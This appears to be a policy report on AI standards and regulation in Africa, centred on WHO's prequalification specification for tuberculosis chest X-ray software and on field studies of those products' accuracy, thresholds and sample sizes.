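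Part 2 also describes global properties, which hold for all possible inputs. These are easier to define when each input has a meaning of its own, as in ISO's example of an aircraft collision avoidance system, than when the inputs are pixels. They may therefore suit credit models better than models that read X-rays. A lender could try to prove, for instance, that a rise in income alone never lowers any applicant's score, although this would not show that the scores predict repayment.

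### Testing in unfamiliar conditions

Part 3, on statistical methods, is more relevant to the problem of the second hospital. It is still a draft, and ISO members finished voting on it on 28 April 2026. The text (ISO, 2025) distinguishes unusual conditions within a system's intended use from conditions outside it, which it calls out-of-distribution. For speech recognition designed for the German spoken in Germany, a bad microphone is an unusual condition within the intended use, while an Austrian speaker is out-of-distribution.

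A different mix of familiar users can also change a program's overall performance. Suppose a TB detection program finds 90% of cases among people without HIV and 70% among people with it. Its overall sensitivity is 88% where 10% of TB patients have HIV, but 78% where 60% do, even though the program performs the same on each group in both places.

Under the draft, a developer must specify the disturbances that the system should withstand, set thresholds and justify them. The developer then tests the system against each disturbance separately where possible, and against meaningful combinations. The draft also requires regular checks against the same thresholds after deployment, using data collected from actual use. This would supply much of the method that Article 15 of the EU's AI Act lacks.

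The developer still chooses the intended use and the thresholds. A company could specify adults in South Korean hospitals as the intended use and probably comply without testing on any African images, since the draft describes tests outside the intended use as helpful information for users.

### Attacks, faulty equipment and the American framework

The newest international document on AI security is ISO/IEC 27090 (ISO, 2026), which gives guidance on attacks specific to AI. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a consultant's commentary, the standard covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, with about a page on each, but largely ignores attacks by insiders and accidental causes such as bugs and power problems. These omissions matter to a rural clinic, which may lose more hours to power cuts than to attackers, and to a bank, which has to worry about employees with access to its fraud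 model.

ETSI, the third of the recognised European standards bodies, goes beyond guidance and sets requirements. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) sets out 13 principles, covering everything from design to the disposal of data and models. They include securing the supply chain, documenting data and prompts, and monitoring the system's behaviour. In *A world first* (2026), ETSI invites countries everywhere to adopt the standard. The standard's companion guide has worked examples on a fraud detection system and a hospital chatbot that gives health advice. The standard is free, which makes it an easy starting point for a small firm.

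Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to danger. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report (ISO, 2024), covers both AI used as part of a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. For example, if AI adjusted the flow of a hospital drip, a simple mechanism could stop the pump at a fixed maximum regardless of the AI's output. A more detailed series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will succeed the report. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series also covers how security threats can affect safety. ISO plans to include a part with examples. This work matters more for pumps and surgical robots than for AI software that reads X-rays, which controls no equipment.

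The American framework, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), is voluntary guidance for any organisation and requires no certification. NIST is also planning a version for operators of critical infrastructure, which was at the concept note stage in April 2026.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) can change with American politics. It now notes that a White House plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The vocabulary is changing too, and the new draft of NIST's guide to attacks on AI systems, previously written by Vassilev and colleagues, calls the systems "SI", for "super intelligence". An African regulator that refers to a NIST document should therefore specify the edition.

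| Document | Subject | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on attacks against AI | Published on 14 October 2026 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security requirements for AI | Adopted on 8 December 2025; the deadline for national adoption in Europe was 30 September 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety | Published in January 2024 |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | More detailed series on the same subject | In preparation; comments on the draft examples closed on 11 April 2026 |
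| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary risk management | Version 1.0 dates from January 2023; revision in progress |
| NIST guide to attacks on AI | Terms, attacks and defences | New draft of 9 November 2026, open for comment until 18 December |

### African standards bodies and the international committee

The American National Standards Institute runs the secretariat of SC 42. ISO's national members have the right to be represented on any committee whose subject interests them, so African members can join SC 42 and help shape its drafts. This requires specialists with time to read the drafts. Rwanda's standards board, for example, manages more than 4,130 standards on subjects from food to chemicals.

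A national body can also adopt a finished standard without having worked on it, and the process can be simple. The Bureau of Indian Standards produced *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) by adding a national foreword to the international text, and published it seven months after the original.

The national bodies of Kenya, South Africa, Nigeria, Rwanda, Egypt and Ghana could do the same. It is unclear which of them have adopted or written AI standards, or which take an active part in SC 42. Neither ISO membership nor a government AI strategy shows this, so a supplier has to check each body's catalogue and SC 42's membership list.

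The African Organisation for Standardisation (ARSO), an African Union agency, works to align standards across the continent. ARSO's *13th Continental Essay Competition Concept Note* (2025) says that the African free-trade agreement calls on states to adopt ARSO's harmonised standards, meaning standards common to several countries. An AI standard from ARSO could therefore be adopted more widely than one from a single national body. Unlike in the EU, however, meeting a harmonised standard does not create a presumption of legal compliance.

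In October 2025, ARSO and ISO signed the five-year Kigali Agreement, under which they will coordinate the development of standards and try to align national and regional ones (ISO, 2025). ISO's announcement does not mention AI, but the agreement is modelled on the Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN. Under that agreement, CEN and CENELEC's joint AI committee worked with SC 42 on part 2 of the robustness series. If ARSO used the Kigali Agreement in the same way, African engineers could influence an AI standard before its definitions were fixed.

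### The African Union's strategy and the proposed safety institute

African Union (AU) ministers adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra in July 2024. Its 15 action areas include adopting technical standards for AI safety and security across the continent and expanding Africa's role in global AI governance. Under the strategy, the AU Commission should hold an annual conference on AI safety and security and plan five years of implementation that allows for differences between countries. Member states should write national strategies and develop "innovative and agile regulatory instruments" for the risks of advanced AI.

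The strategy makes recommendations but imposes no duties on companies. National strategies generally don't impose any either, and bills don't until they become law. A state without a binding law specifically on AI may still regulate AI through data protection law or a sector regulator, as Nigeria does with its standard for automated anti-money-laundering systems.

Segun and colleagues found that 26.8% of African states surveyed showed activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The figure draws on the Global Index on Responsible AI, for which researchers in each country gather evidence of what governments and other organisations are doing. The AU has 55 members, and 11 out of 41 is the only fraction with a denominator of 55 or less that rounds to 26.8%, so about 30 of the African states in the survey showed no such activity.

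The figure counts every country with "any concrete activity", so a country with a single guideline may count the same as one that tests products. The Index's first edition appeared in 2024, too early to show any effect of the AU strategy.

Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute as part of a five-point plan. The plan also includes public education about AI, policies to protect the people most vulnerable to its harms, an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and an annual AU forum on AI safety and security, similar to the conference in the AU's own strategy. The United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and others set up safety institutes after the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. In August 2025, Africa had teams that respond to computer security incidents but no AI safety institute, and it is unclear how far the proposal has advanced since.

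The proposal goes well beyond faulty products to cover risks such as election disinformation, surveillance and dependence on foreign cloud companies. An institute with such a broad remit might have little time for credit models and AI tools that read X-rays. The language tests would be more directly useful, since even the Nigerian model N-ATLAS did worse in Pidgin than in English.

### Adopting foreign standards or writing local ones

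Trade is the best argument for adoption. In *The role of standards in Africa’s AI strategy*, Serwano argues that international standards would help African countries build compatible systems and help their start-ups compete abroad. Serwano works for BSI, which sells standards and certification, but the argument is sound. A company in Accra that had to meet a different AI standard in each of Africa’s 54 countries might never expand beyond Ghana. A certificate that European customers recognise is also more useful to it than an unfamiliar one.

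Adopting an international standard is also quicker than writing a new one. Specialists from many countries took about four years to write ISO/IEC 27090, while India adopted ISO/IEC 42001 in seven months. A body that starts writing its own AI security standard now might finish after the attacks have changed.

In Graphic Online's *Africa capable of meeting international standards*, ARSO's president, Alex Dodoo, rejects the widespread belief that African countries cannot meet international standards, pointing to the continent's technical expertise and institutions. He may well be right about the ability, but compliance still costs money. The text of ISO/IEC 42001 alone costs 225 Swiss francs, before any spending on staff time or an audit, and a country without qualified auditors has to bring them in from abroad. Local standards also cost money to write and maintain, and to train people to check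 compliance.

The stronger arguments for local standards are that they can fit local conditions and give countries a say in the rules. In *Standards help unlock trustworthy AI opportunities for all*, Lamanauskas describes "extreme imbalances" between regions in who holds patents, releases AI tools and has the skills to use them. Lamanauskas is deputy head of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, and wants governments, industry, civil society and technical experts to contribute to standard-setting. A country that only adopts finished standards has no say in which operating conditions they cover, so they may cover noisy microphones in detail but include little on week-long power cuts.

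These arguments apply differently to different standards. Rewriting 42001 for Kenya or Egypt would bring little benefit, because responsibilities, records and reviews work much the same way everywhere. Local firms could also lose recognition abroad. ETSI's security requirements also suit other countries fairly well and are free. For robustness, the methods in the 24029 series apply anywhere, but the conditions and thresholds do not. African bodies could adopt the methods unchanged and add their own annex. For TB software, the annex could require separate results for people with HIV and for former miners, tests on the X-ray machines that local clinics own, and a count of the hours when the program gave no answer.

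Such an annex would work better as a single ARSO document than as dozens of national ones, provided that ARSO let countries vary the mix of patients in the test images. Southern Africa needs far more test images from people with HIV than North Africa does. The annex would also need a shared collection of X-rays with laboratory-confirmed diagnoses, kept out of makers' training data. Building that collection would probably take longer than agreeing on the text.

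## WHO's specification for tuberculosis X-ray software and the African regulators who would use it

Much of that annex already exists for software that looks for TB on chest X-rays in place of a human reader. The World Health Organization (WHO) published a specification for this software in 2025. A 2024 draft covered people with HIV, poor-quality images, heat, dust and power supply. The specification is for makers who want prequalification, WHO's assessment of a health product's quality, safety and performance. It is a sector standard of the kind Bisconti and Galisai proposed, and it gives reviewers something to measure. But its main test assesses the software at only one point in time, and few African regulators are equipped to monitor the product afterwards.

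### How prequalification and reliance work

WHO started prequalification in the 1980s to guide vaccine purchases by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, and later extended it to medicines and diagnostic tests. *Do we need prequalification of AI as a medical device* (Mateen, Aryeetey and Darko, 2025) explains that international buyers consult the resulting list of products when deciding what to purchase. It adds that national regulators can use WHO's assessment instead of doing a full review of their own, although each country must still authorise the product.

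Using WHO's assessment in this way is called reliance. A regulator can also rely on another country's regulator, and WHO (2026) lists 12 device authorities for this purpose, including those of the United States, the European Union, China and Brazil, but none from Africa. WHO drew the list from authorities that its prequalification programme already recognised and from the management committee of an international forum of device regulators. Eglovitch (2026), in *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators*, reports that the status is temporary while WHO evaluates each authority. A regulator in Malawi that uses the list is therefore trusting an authority's general standing, which is weak evidence of skill in assessing AI. WHO also leaves the relying regulator responsible for the decision.

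A WHO policy department must endorse TB software before its maker can apply for prequalification, according to WHO's *Prequalification of Medical Devices*. WHO approved six products at this stage in June 2025, according to its announcement, which EATG reproduced in *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). In a brochure, "WHO-approved" may refer to this endorsement rather than to prequalification.

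The next step, according to WHO's *Prequalification Procedure and Fees*, is a full or abridged assessment. In a full assessment, WHO reviews a dossier of evidence, inspects the manufacturing site and checks the labelling, including the instructions for use. If a recognised authority has already assessed the product stringently, WHO may accept an abridged dossier, but it still inspects the site and checks the labelling. In 2026 a full assessment costs $18,700 per product and an abridged one $8,800, plus an annual fee of $4,400. All three fees rise by 10% in 2027. They are small compared with the cost of testing thousands of people for TB.

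TB software became eligible for WHO device prequalification only in 2026, as part of a pilot. In April, WHO (2026) was recruiting outside experts to review manufacturers' documents. By mid-year, WHO's prequalification page listed the software as eligible but named no product that had passed.

### Software that replaces the reader

WHO (2021) said that software may replace human readers of digital chest X-rays for people aged 15 and over. This recommendation covers screening, which looks for likely TB cases in a population, and triage, which decides the next step for people with symptoms or other warning signs. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low.

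The specification follows that recommendation. In a draft of 9 February, WHO (2024) limited it to software that replaces the human reader, not software that only assists one. The final version, TSS/MDV-01, was out by 8 May 2025, when the Pai Global TB Group congratulated members who had contributed to it (*TB screening*, 2025). The final version may differ from the draft in details such as sample sizes.

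WHO keeps the scope narrow because its 2021 recommendation drew on evidence that such software performed about as well as a human reader. A new product must therefore be for the same use and show comparable performance. This makes sense, because a radiologist can catch the mistakes of a product that assists them, and evidence from that setting would not show how the product performs without a radiologist.

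Even where the software replaces the radiologist, WHO's draft assumes that a trained radiographer takes the X-ray, judges its quality and notices implants or foreign objects. A clinic without a radiographer does not meet this assumption, though it may need the software most. The draft also excludes scans of X-ray film, so prequalification would offer no assurance to a clinic that still uses film.

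### The device standards behind it

The draft uses existing medical device standards for much of the dossier and adds its own requirements for countries with "more challenging conditions".

| Document | Subject | What a maker of TB software would show |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13485 | Quality management for device makers | Working procedures for design, suppliers, complaints and corrections |
| ISO 14971, with the guidance AAMI CR34971 | Risk management, and how to apply it to AI | The hazards it identified, how it controlled them and why the remaining risk is acceptable |
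| IEC 62304 | The life cycle of medical software | Records of requirements, versions, tests and outside components |
| IEC 62366-1 | Usability | That clinic staff who are not radiologists can use the software safely |
| Good machine learning practice | Ten principles from American, Canadian and British regulators | Representative patients, test images kept apart from training images, and monitoring in use |

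ISO 14971, IEC 62304 and WHO's draft cover different steps in handling each hazard. Suppose a clinic runs a ten-year-old's X-ray through software intended for people aged 15 and over. Under ISO 14971, the maker identifies this misuse, estimates the harm and chooses a control, such as a warning when the age entered is too low. Under IEC 62304, it writes the warning into the software's requirements and tests it. WHO's draft requires a record linking the hazard, the requirement and the test, so a reviewer can see whether the maker dealt with the hazard it identified.

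Like ISO/IEC 42001, ISO 13485 covers the maker's organisation and not the product's accuracy, so the draft also requires clinical evidence. The machine learning principles address accuracy more directly. One calls for test data from patients who represent the intended population, and another calls for tests under clinically relevant conditions. But each principle is only one sentence long and sets no limits.

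Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, reviewed 70 studies and reported a lack of universally accepted standards for AI devices on risk management, clinical evidence, bias and change management, among other subjects. Some companies use American guidance to help them comply with the European rules. WHO's draft specification also recommends American guidance on software changes. It recommends, but does not require, the AI guidance that accompanies ISO 14971.

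### Poor images, patient groups and local conditions

Under WHO's draft, the software should recognise X-rays that are too poor to interpret and alert the user, and the maker must test this ability. The software must also accept images in DICOM, the standard medical format, which includes details about how the machine took the image. The draft rules out JPEG files, partly because their compression can discard information that matters for diagnosis.

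Rejecting images makes the software safer, but it can make the results look better than they are. Suppose 200 people with TB have an X-ray, and the software rejects 20 of the images and flags 162 of the other 180. Its sensitivity is 90% if the maker leaves out the rejected images and 81% if the maker includes them. The draft requires a diagram of how participants moved through each study, so a reviewer could find the missing 20, but it sets no limit on how many images the software may reject.

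The draft also requires test images from a suitable mix of people. It lists race, age, sex, obesity, low body weight, smoking, previous TB, HIV and other illnesses, and requires enough cases from each important group to estimate performance in that group. It does not name former miners, although "other comorbidities" could include them.

The data must cover at least two of WHO's six regions, but neither has to be Africa, so a maker could meet this requirement with images from India and Vietnam. Other parts of the draft are stricter, saying that the data should match the patients in every country where the maker sells the software, and that the maker should consider at least one field study with the intended users in low- and middle-income countries. An African regulator would be wise to ask which countries the images came from before relying on the result.

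Annex A of the draft is a checklist of conditions for the maker's risk analysis. It includes:

- **Environment:** temperature, humidity, altitude, dust and mechanical stress.
- **Infrastructure:** the stability of the power supply, backup power, networks, maintenance and software updates.
- **Staff and patients:** training in radiation and image quality, the ages and body types of patients, and how common other diseases are.

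The annex gives no figures for temperature, dust levels or hours of backup power. The manufacturer decides how each condition could cause harm and how to respond. For example, it might offer a version that runs on a laptop for clinics with unreliable networks. The draft requires tests of both online and offline operation, including the time to a result, but it doesn't require a count of the hours when the software gives no result.

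The checklist also fits poorly with the draft's scope. Heat and dust mostly damage hardware, but the draft excludes hardware safety and performance. WHO may still ask for documents about the hardware, but prequalification would be limited evidence that a laptop supplied with the software will keep working through a hot season in a screening van.

### How many people a study needs

In the main clinical study, the software and at least three radiologists independently read X-rays of the same patients, and a laboratory test for TB bacteria determines which readings are correct. The study is meant to show that the software is not much worse than the radiologists, and an annex to WHO's draft calculates how many people it needs.

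In one of its examples, human readers find 90% of people with TB and the software is expected to find 85%. The largest acceptable shortfall, called the non-inferiority margin, is 10 percentage points. If the true shortfall is 5 points, the study needs 758 people with confirmed TB to have a 90% chance of showing that the shortfall is smaller than 10 points.

To see why so many patients are needed, suppose the readers find 682 of the 758 and the software finds 644. The readers find 90 patients whom the software misses, and the software finds 52 whom the readers miss, so the difference is 38 patients, or 5 points. Chance could have made the software look better than it is, but the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the shortfall is about 7.6 points, which is within the margin. With only 190 patients and the same proportions, the upper end would be just over 10 points, and the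 maker could not prove that the same software was within the margin.

The number of cases needed therefore depends on the distance between the expected shortfall and the margin. If the maker expected a shortfall of 1 point, 257 cases would be enough. With a 5-point shortfall and a margin of 20 points, which the draft also considers, the study would need 136.

In a screening study, nobody knows in advance who has TB. If a share *p* of the population has it, the number of people to test is roughly

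*N* = 758 / *p*.

This gives 15,160 people at 5% prevalence and 75,800 at 1%. The draft's figures are higher, at 16,560 and 84,800, because they allow for samples with fewer cases than expected. People without TB help to measure specificity but not sensitivity. At 1% prevalence, the draft's figure means the maker tests about 112 people for each case it needs.

A case-control study avoids most of this work by using X-rays from people already known to have TB or not to have it, but its results can mislead. If the people with TB are very ill and the others are healthy, the software can easily tell them apart, as Akhtar and colleagues' comparison groups showed. The draft gives preference to studies that recruit people before anyone knows their diagnosis, and allows well-designed case-control studies as a supplement.

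The 758 TB patients are also the number needed for a single group. If a regulator wanted equally strong evidence for people with HIV, and 10% of the TB patients in a study had HIV, the study would need 7,580 TB patients. Recruiting at HIV clinics would be far cheaper. The draft does not specify which groups must each include 758.

The draft's recommended minimum sample sizes are not fully consistent with each other. For a case-control study, it recommends at least 760 people with TB, which matches the assumption that the software is 5 points worse. For a screening study at 2% prevalence, it recommends more than 15,350 people, which matches a shortfall of 1 point and would produce only about 307 cases. Under the 5-point assumption, which the annex treats as more realistic, the screening study would need 41,900 people, so a maker could meet the recommended minimum and still have too small a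 study.

The 5-point assumption allows for thresholds shifting in practice. When WHO evaluated earlier products, it chose each threshold after the results were in, so that sensitivity would be 90%, but a clinic has to choose its threshold beforehand. The draft requires makers to state the threshold they recommend and whether different populations or countries need different ones, which addresses a problem that Akhtar and colleagues found in their models.

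How much the margin matters to patients depends on whether a radiologist is available. If 200 people in a screening campaign have TB, readers who find 90% of cases miss 20, and software that is 10 points less sensitive, the most the margin allows, misses 40. Missing 20 more cases is a serious loss where a radiologist could have read the X-rays. Where there is no radiologist, software that finds 160 cases may be a large improvement, provided the laboratory can test everyone it flags. The annex notes that extra testing after false alarms often makes such software unaffordable for screening, and suggests that matching human specificity might then be better than matching human sensitivity.

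### Software that changes after listing

Mateen and colleagues argue that prequalification suits vaccines and medicines better than AI. A medicine stays the same and acts on human biology, which varies fairly little, while a model's accuracy depends heavily on the images it receives and the conditions of use, so a single validation study cannot guarantee how well it will perform elsewhere or later. They conclude that WHO's clinical requirements are not even "a useful litmus test".

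This critique goes too far, because a test on patients from two world regions would probably expose a product as fragile as Akhtar and colleagues' TB classifier, and keeping that product out of clinics would justify the effort of testing. But the critique is right that results can become outdated. A 2026 study is weak evidence of how software will perform in a clinic that replaces its X-ray machine in 2028.

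They also object that the sample-size calculation uses methods from drug trials instead of newer methods for validating models. That seems a smaller problem, because a specification for software that replaces a human reader has to require some comparison between the two, and a non-inferiority study compares them directly.

Makers also change their software deliberately, which is a harder problem for regulators. Requiring a new application for every update delays useful repairs, but a regulator that requires none may lose track of what clinics are running. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this with a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes which changes it may make, how it will test each one and what results the new version must achieve. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then make those changes without a new application,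 but must apply again for anything outside the plan.

A plan for TB software might allow the maker to adjust the threshold for a new model of X-ray machine. It could require the maker to test the new setting on 1,000 images not used in training, and to release the update only if sensitivity stayed at or above 88% and specificity did not fall. Adding children to the intended patients would be outside the plan, because it would change what the software is for.

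Mateen and colleagues point out that such plans could make WHO's list differ from national approvals. WHO might have prequalified version 4.0 while clinics in Ghana were running version 4.3 under a plan that the national regulator had accepted. A regulator relying on WHO's report would then be reading about a version the clinics were not using.

Makers that change their software can apply to WHO for a change assessment, which costs $3,300 in 2026. In its guidance, WHO (2025) expects them to assess the risk of each change. WHO's draft also requires a version history and a maintenance plan, and it recommends that makers consider the FDA's guidance on change control plans. WHO could also assess the change control plan as part of the dossier and publish which software versions it covers. African regulators would still need to check that the test images in the plan come from patients like those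 in their own countries.

### No test of benefit to patients

Prequalification does not show that using the software improves anyone's health or is worth the money. WHO leaves these questions out because they need separate studies, which are the responsibility of health ministries and TB programmes. It considers those studies when it writes treatment and screening guidelines. A single global answer would be of limited use, because the same software could help a district with spare laboratory capacity but overwhelm one without it.

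Mateen and colleagues accept that this division is normal for prequalification but think it suits TB software poorly, because experts dispute whether the software is cost-effective. They cite a trial in Malawi as part of the evidence that it is not. They also question what prequalification adds when many countries already use such products and strict regulators have approved several. One answer is that European or US regulators can approve a product without requiring tests on people with HIV or considering dust and power cuts. Still, a ministry could easily mistake a place on WHO's list for advice to buy, even though the specification states that it is not designed for procurement.

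### Who would enforce it

WHO can remove a product from its list if an audit finds that it no longer meets the specification. Buyers can also press suppliers to meet standards. WHO has announced that after 31 December 2026 UN agencies may buy only molecular TB tests that it has both recommended and prequalified. That rule does not cover X-ray software, but the Global Drug Facility, which buys TB supplies for many countries, is running its own check of software suppliers. According to i+solutions' *Diagnostics, Medical Devices and Laboratory Supplies Procurement Notices* (2026), suppliers have until the end of December to show that they meet the facility's quality and technical requirements, and those that do may bid for contracts.

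Only a national authority can inspect a clinic in Tamale or order a hospital to stop using a faulty version of the software, and it needs legal powers to do so. The WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Critical call* (2024) reports that 34 countries, or 85%, had an authority for medical devices, but 21 had no published national law that set up a framework for regulating these devices. Only nine had all the laws, regulations and guidelines that WHO recommends.

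Ghana is furthest ahead on AI. Mateen and colleagues describe its Food and Drugs Authority as the only regulator in sub-Saharan Africa that systematically reviews AI devices. Their affiliations include the Ghanaian authority and the African Medicines Agency, so they have inside knowledge but are not neutral. Ghana FDA is also the first chair of a continental committee on device assessment, which Adom Online's *FOAMEDDMS celebrates Ghana’s leadership in medical device regulation* describes as part of the African Medical Devices Forum. The committee could let other countries draw on Ghana's experience.

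South Africa has guidance on AI devices but a weaker system for applying it. In September 2025, the South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA, 2025) told companies that AI devices must comply with the same essential principles of safety and performance as other devices. The guidance covers medical image analysis and applies to both standalone software, including mobile apps, and software inside a machine, so it clearly includes TB X-ray readers. But allAfrica's *Medical Devices Aren't Regulated in SA, but That Is Set to Change* reported a month later that South Africa did not yet register medical devices, although SAHPRA had the legal mandate to regulate them. Without registration, SAHPRA has no routine opportunity to examine each product's evidence before hospitals start using the product. WHO's assessment would be especially useful there, but SAHPRA would need a registration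 process to use it in.

The African Medicines Agency, an African Union body in Kigali, is now operational, according to the EU-Africa Chamber's *African health ministers adopt new strategy to bolster medical regulatory systems*. The agency could bring national experts together to review one TB product for many countries, which would save scarce staff time. National authorities would still decide whether to authorise it and would have to collect reports of missed cases from their own clinics.

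WHO rates regulators on a scale from 1 to 4, where level 3 means a stable, well-functioning system. WHO Regional Office for Africa (2025) counted seven national authorities at that level, up from two in 2018. But a country can earn the rating for one kind of product and not another. Mateen and colleagues found in December 2025 that no authority in sub-Saharan Africa had reached level 3 for devices. More recent African announcements concern other products. WHO's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection* (2026) reports that Mozambique became the tenth African country at level 3, and SAHPRA's *South Africa Maintains WHO Maturity Level 3 (ML3) for Vaccine Regulation* (2026) reports that South Africa kept its rating for vaccines. No regulator in the world had reached level 4 for devices until Singapore's did in March 2026 (HSA, 2026).

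Mateen and colleagues propose two ways for WHO to take this weakness into account. In the more modest one, WHO would keep checking makers against international standards, but a country could rely on the result only if its regulator met a set standard for monitoring AI devices in use. In the more ambitious one, national and regional bodies would do the routine assessments, and WHO would concentrate on generative AI. It would audit confidential files on how a company built its model and issue a digital certificate for the exact version. Each country could then check the certificate and test only whether the model works for its own patients.

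Requiring local monitoring is the right way to address the limits of one-off validation, because only clinics that use the software can notice when it starts to miss cases. But if WHO required level 3 for devices, it could shut out most or all of sub-Saharan Africa, and clinics there might go on using the same software without any assessment. A lower requirement would be more practical: a country could begin with a named official who receives incident reports, a record of which version each clinic runs, and laboratory tests on a sample of the people whom the software clears.

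## Tuberculosis X-ray software in African clinics

African clinics began using software to find TB on chest X-rays years before WHO's prequalification pilot opened in 2026. At Hamisi Sub-County Hospital in western Kenya, for example, a portable X-ray machine with AI helps staff identify possible cases within minutes, according to *Diagnosing TB earlier with AI-enabled X-rays*, an article by the health non-profit PATH. Studies from southern and eastern Africa show that the best products are accurate enough to be useful, but that a software setting that works in one place can miss a third of cases in another.

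### From image to score

The software passes an X-ray through a neural network that its developers trained on many labelled images. The early layers pick out edges and patches, and later layers combine them into larger patterns, such as a cavity in the lung. The last layer produces a single abnormality score, from 0 to 100 in some products and from 0 to 1 in others. People who score above the threshold have a sputum test, often Xpert, which looks for the DNA of TB bacteria.

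A score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of TB. The chance also depends on how common TB is among the people screened, and on how often people without TB get the same score:

odds of TB after the score = odds of TB before it × *L*,

where *L* is how many times more common that score is among people with TB than among people without it. Suppose *L* is 10 for a score of 60. In a clinic where 5% of coughing patients have TB, the odds rise from 1:19 to 10:19, a chance of about 34%. In a village where 0.5% of people have TB, the same score means a chance of about 5%. And if many of the clinic's patients have lung scars that also tend to score 60, *L* might be only 3, and the chance there would be about 14%.

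Scoring scales also differ between products. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 commercial products on X-rays from South Africa's national TB survey of 2017–19. The sample had 258 people with laboratory-confirmed TB and 516 without. With the threshold set at the midpoint of the scale, as some makers recommend, the most sensitive product detected 89.1% of cases and two others detected fewer than half.

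Thresholds taken from earlier evaluations also performed poorly. An earlier evaluation of the same version of CAD4TB, a Dutch product, had given a threshold of 50 out of 100. In the South African sample, that threshold would have found only 165 of the 258 people with tuberculosis (64%). Finding 90% of them required a threshold of 3.

### The six products WHO approved

WHO's 2021 recommendation drew on evidence from three products: CAD4TB, qXR from India and INSIGHT CXR from South Korea. New versions and competitors followed, so in 2024 WHO invited manufacturers to submit their software for independent evaluation. FIND, a Geneva organisation that works on diagnostic tests, assessed the products, and a WHO advisory group made its decisions in January 2025. WHO's policy statement *Use of computer-aided detection software for tuberculosis screening* (2025) lists six products that met its performance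 standard, the original three plus DrAid, Genki and InferRead DR Chest. WHO kept its 2021 recommendation conditional.

FIND tests tuberculosis X-ray software on images it does not share with developers, so they cannot train their software on them. *FIND Validation Platform chest radiography datasets for independent CAD evaluation in tuberculosis* (Arentz and Ruhwald, 2024) describes almost 20,000 of these X-rays, taken from published studies in five of WHO's six regions. FIND reported its results separately for screening in the community and in health facilities, where more people are ill. Its accuracy figures are in an annex to the policy statement. WHO's announcement, which EATG reproduced, gave no figures or thresholds, so a buyer who read only that would learn that six products had passed but not which was best.

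*A multi-country head-to-head accuracy comparison* (Worodria, Castro and colleagues, 2026) does rank them. It tested all six, plus the South African product Radify, on 3,901 adults who had coughed for at least two weeks. The patients came from outpatient clinics in Madagascar, South Africa, Tanzania, Uganda and three Asian countries. At 90% sensitivity, specificity ranged from 30.9% to 73.5%, with CAD4TB the highest. Of the six products on WHO's list, only CAD4TB, qXR and INSIGHT CXR reached 70%, the minimum target for a test that decides who needs a laboratory test.

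The six products are clearly not interchangeable, but these results do not show that WHO was wrong to approve them, because WHO was judging them for screening and the study included only people with a long cough. WHO's targets are also rising. In August 2025, it published new ones for three types of screening test (WHO, 2025). *Bridging the analog divide* (Codlin, Dao and colleagues, 2026) gives the minimum for the type with high sensitivity and high specificity as 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. None of the seven products reached that level among the coughing patients.

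### Scarred lungs, HIV and TB that X-rays do not show

The clearest problem is false positives among former TB patients, whose old scars can look like active disease. Among people without current TB in Qin and colleagues' sample, qXR at a threshold of 0.5 correctly cleared 87.3% of those who had never had the disease but only 37.3% of those who had. Using a separate threshold for former patients did not solve this. At 90% sensitivity, specificity was still 33.0% for them, compared with 66.2% for everyone else. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review by Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), cites a similar result from Zambia, where two products had a specificity of about 60% among people without past TB and 22–24% among those with it.

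HIV changes how TB looks on an X-ray, and the greater danger for people with HIV is that the software misses a case. In another Zambian study in Chen and colleagues' review, sensitivity was 82% among people with HIV and 90% among people without it, while specificity was 65% and 72%, respectively. In Maputo, Mozambique, qXR flagged 58 of 116 people with advanced HIV whose records showed a TB diagnosis. Laboratories had confirmed only 24 of those diagnoses, so the software's true sensitivity there is unknown.

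Qin and colleagues found that most products were somewhat less accurate in people with HIV, but no difference was statistically significant. This is compatible with the Zambian result, because only 65 people in their sample had both HIV and TB, too few to detect an eight-point drop reliably. Newer software may also work better in people with HIV, since earlier evaluations of CAD4TB, including one in Lusaka, had found it significantly worse in this group.

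Chen and colleagues conclude that a low score should never delay a test that someone with HIV needs. WHO already recommends a rapid molecular test and a urine test as the first step for people with HIV who have TB symptoms, whatever an X-ray shows.

Some TB does not show on X-rays. In a study in rural South Africa that Chen and colleagues cite, almost 80% of people with confirmed TB had no symptoms, and expert radiologists read the X-rays of 19 out of 99 as normal. Software that matched the radiologists perfectly would have missed the same 19.

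Many accuracy studies miss people who have TB but neither symptoms nor an abnormal X-ray, because they take sputum only from people with at least one of these signs. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are probably too high for this reason. In Lesotho's national survey, the estimated share of people with TB ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on the assumptions made about those without a conclusive TB result. These assumptions also changed the software's apparent accuracy.

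### Choosing a threshold when tests are scarce

Suppose a district screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have TB, and can choose between two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | 90% and 60% | 80% and 75% |
| Cases found | 90 | 80 |
| Cases missed | 10 | 20 |
| False alarms | 3,960 | 2,475 |
| Sputum tests needed | 4,050 | 2,555 |
| Tests per case found | 45 | 32 |

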